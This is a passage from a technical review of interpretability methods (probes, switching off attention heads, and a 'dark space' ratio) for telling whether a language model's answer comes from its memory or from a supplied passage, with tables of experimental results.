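This is the best evidence here that the count measures something about the source of an answer. However, the probe may partly detect whether the answer appears in the prompt. In an ordinary conflict, the prompt contains the substitute but not the original, so a detector that only checked whether the answer was in the prompt would also agree with the count.

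Brink and colleagues tested for this by placing the correct answer in an unrelated passage. The probe's performance fell to 0.72, still well above chance, while a more complex probe fell to 0.54. Classifiers given only the wording of the training passages, without activations, also reached 0.65 to 0.67. Such shortcuts therefore probably account for some, but not all, of the agreement.

A probe can also examine cases where the passage and the model's memory agree, so that counting answers cannot show which one the model used. When a model remembered the answer and also had a passage containing it, the probe classified 87.1 per cent of responses as coming from the passage. If that is right, models mostly use the passage when they could use either source, although a bias towards answers that appear in the prompt would have a similar effect.

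In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) trained one probe to detect a conflict between Llama-3-8B's memory and the given text, and another to predict which source the model would use. The first probe reached about 90 per cent accuracy, peaking around layer 14 of 32, and the second peaked around layer 16. The researchers infer that the model registers the conflict before it selects an answer.

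Fouilhé and colleagues instead converted each layer's activations into word probabilities. In every model family they tested, a clear preference for the remembered or the supplied capital appeared only in the second half of the layers. These results are consistent with each other, but a probe shows only that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

### Attention heads that change sides

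Researchers can test what a component of a model does by switching it off. Many such experiments concern attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) identified "memory heads" in GPT-2 XL, which seemed to promote remembered answers, and "context heads", which seemed to promote answers from the supplied text. If each head had a fixed role, its activity would directly indicate whether an answer came from memory or from the text.

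Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that attention heads do not have fixed roles. They gave Gemma-2B false capitals, either in one sentence or in a coherent passage, and switched off individual heads. The table shows the change in the probability of the false capital, in percentage points, for the four heads with the largest effect in the single-sentence case.

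| Head (layer, number) | Single sentence | Coherent passage |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +18 | +4 |
| 15, 6 | +16 | +8 |
| 9, 3 | +13 | −17 |
| 13, 5 | +11 | −13 |

Two of the four heads promoted the remembered capital when a single sentence stated the false one, since the false capital became more probable without them. When a passage supported the false capital, the same two heads promoted it instead. A tester who had identified "memory heads" using short statements would therefore misinterpret their activity with a longer document.

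The effects of several heads also do not add up. With the coherent passages, the unaltered model gave the true capital a probability of 3 per cent. Switching off the most helpful head raised this to 12 per cent, and switching off the top three raised it to 24 per cent, but switching off the top ten raised it to only 14 per cent. Li, Chen and Tong suggest that changes in earlier layers alter the input to later heads and therefore how those heads behave. They steered models more successfully when they used heads that had the same effect in every type of conflict they tried.

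Tracing the flow of information can still reveal the source of an answer when the answer alone does not. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* also gave GPT-2 XL two statements, one with the remembered answer and one with a false answer. The model gave the remembered answer 97.6 per cent of the time. Tracing showed that it copied this answer from the supporting statement instead of recalling it from the subject's name. Counting remembered answers would have wrongly attributed them to memory, an error that can arise whenever a document contains the remembered answer.

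### The unembedding space

In October 2026, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, proposed a measure of how much a model uses its context that needs neither a probe nor a list of heads. At the end of processing, a table of numbers called the unembedding matrix converts the model's activations into a score for every word it might write. Some patterns of activation have almost no effect on these scores. Kuleshova and colleagues call these the "dark space" and measure their share of the activations:

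DMR(h) = ‖P h‖ / ‖h‖,

where h is the list of activations at one position, P keeps only its dark part and ‖ ‖ is the length of the list as a vector. DMR stands for "Dark Matter Ratio", and a higher value is meant to indicate more use of the context.

To test whether this space matters, they shuffled the dark parts between positions in layers 20 to 23. As a control, they shuffled other parts of the activations, chosen to reduce the model's general ability to predict text by the same amount. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Qwen3-8B preferred the expected answer. In NQ-Swap and ConflictQA, the model is given a contradictory passage, and the expected answer is the one in the passage. The other tests measure recall of facts without a passage.

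| Test | Unaltered | Control | Dark parts shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 88 | 81 | 22 |
| ConflictQA | 98 | 99 | 54 |
| Cities | 100 | 83 | 99 |
| Sports | 95 | 81 | 93 |
| Celebrities | 96 | 80 | 95 |

Shuffling the dark parts greatly reduced Qwen's use of the passages but barely affected its recall of facts. The effect was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B, where the score on NQ-Swap fell from 83 to 65 per cent and the score on ConflictQA fell from 96 to 92. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because changing the activations changed the behaviour.

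However, a model can use the context less without using memory more. On NQ-Swap, disrupting the dark space made the remembered answer more probable, but it also raised the probability of an unrelated answer of the right kind by almost the same amount. Without good access to the passage, the models seemed to fall back on any plausible answer. Subtracting a context score from 100 would therefore overstate the use of memory, just as subtracting the share of substitute answers does.

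Kuleshova and colleagues combined the measure with a separate score for stored knowledge to detect responses that a source does not support. Across three datasets and six models, the detector scored between 0.58 and 0.77. This score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen unsupported response above a supported one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The detector often matched or beat others, but it is still too unreliable to determine where any single answer came from.

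### Do the internal measures confirm the count?

The internal evidence broadly supports the count in simple conflicts. A probe trained without conflicts usually gives the same result, and disrupting the dark space affects reading far more than recall. But when the probe and the count give different results, nobody knows which is wrong. The probe may have misclassified the activations, or the model may have guessed an answer that happened to match the remembered one.

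It would be useful to check a probe by including questions whose answers have only one possible source in the same test. A model can answer questions about invented people only by reading the passage, and closed-book questions only by recall or guessing. If a probe fails on these, its disagreements with the count mean little. The check should cover both short statements and long passages, because attention heads that switch between favouring memory and favouring the text could also mislead a probe.

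These methods require access to a model's activations, and most of the experiments used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. Outside researchers usually can't examine the strongest commercial models in this way, so they have to rely on the models' answers. The table lists what each measure requires and which question researchers can use it to answer.

| Measure | What it needs | Question it answers |
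|---|---|---|
| Memorisation ratio | Documents that contradict the model, and a check on what it remembers | When the model gives one of the two answers, how often is it the remembered one? |
| Persuasion score | The model's probabilities, and any text | How far does this text move the model's answers? |
| Susceptibility score | The model's probabilities, and a representative set of texts | How much do answers about this entity depend on the text? |
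| Unsupported correctness rate | Sources with reliable labels, and an estimate of guessing | How often is the system right when retrieval fails? |
| Parametric proxy rate | Accuracy with correct sources and with random ones | How much of the accuracy remains without a useful source? |
| *MemoReason* gap | Matching real and invented documents | Does the model reason better about familiar subjects? |
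| Source probe | Activations, and training examples with a known source | Does this answer look more like reading or recall? |
| Switching off heads | The ability to alter activations | Which components affect the answer in this type of conflict? |
| Dark Matter Ratio | Activations and the unembedding matrix | How strongly is the model using the supplied text? |
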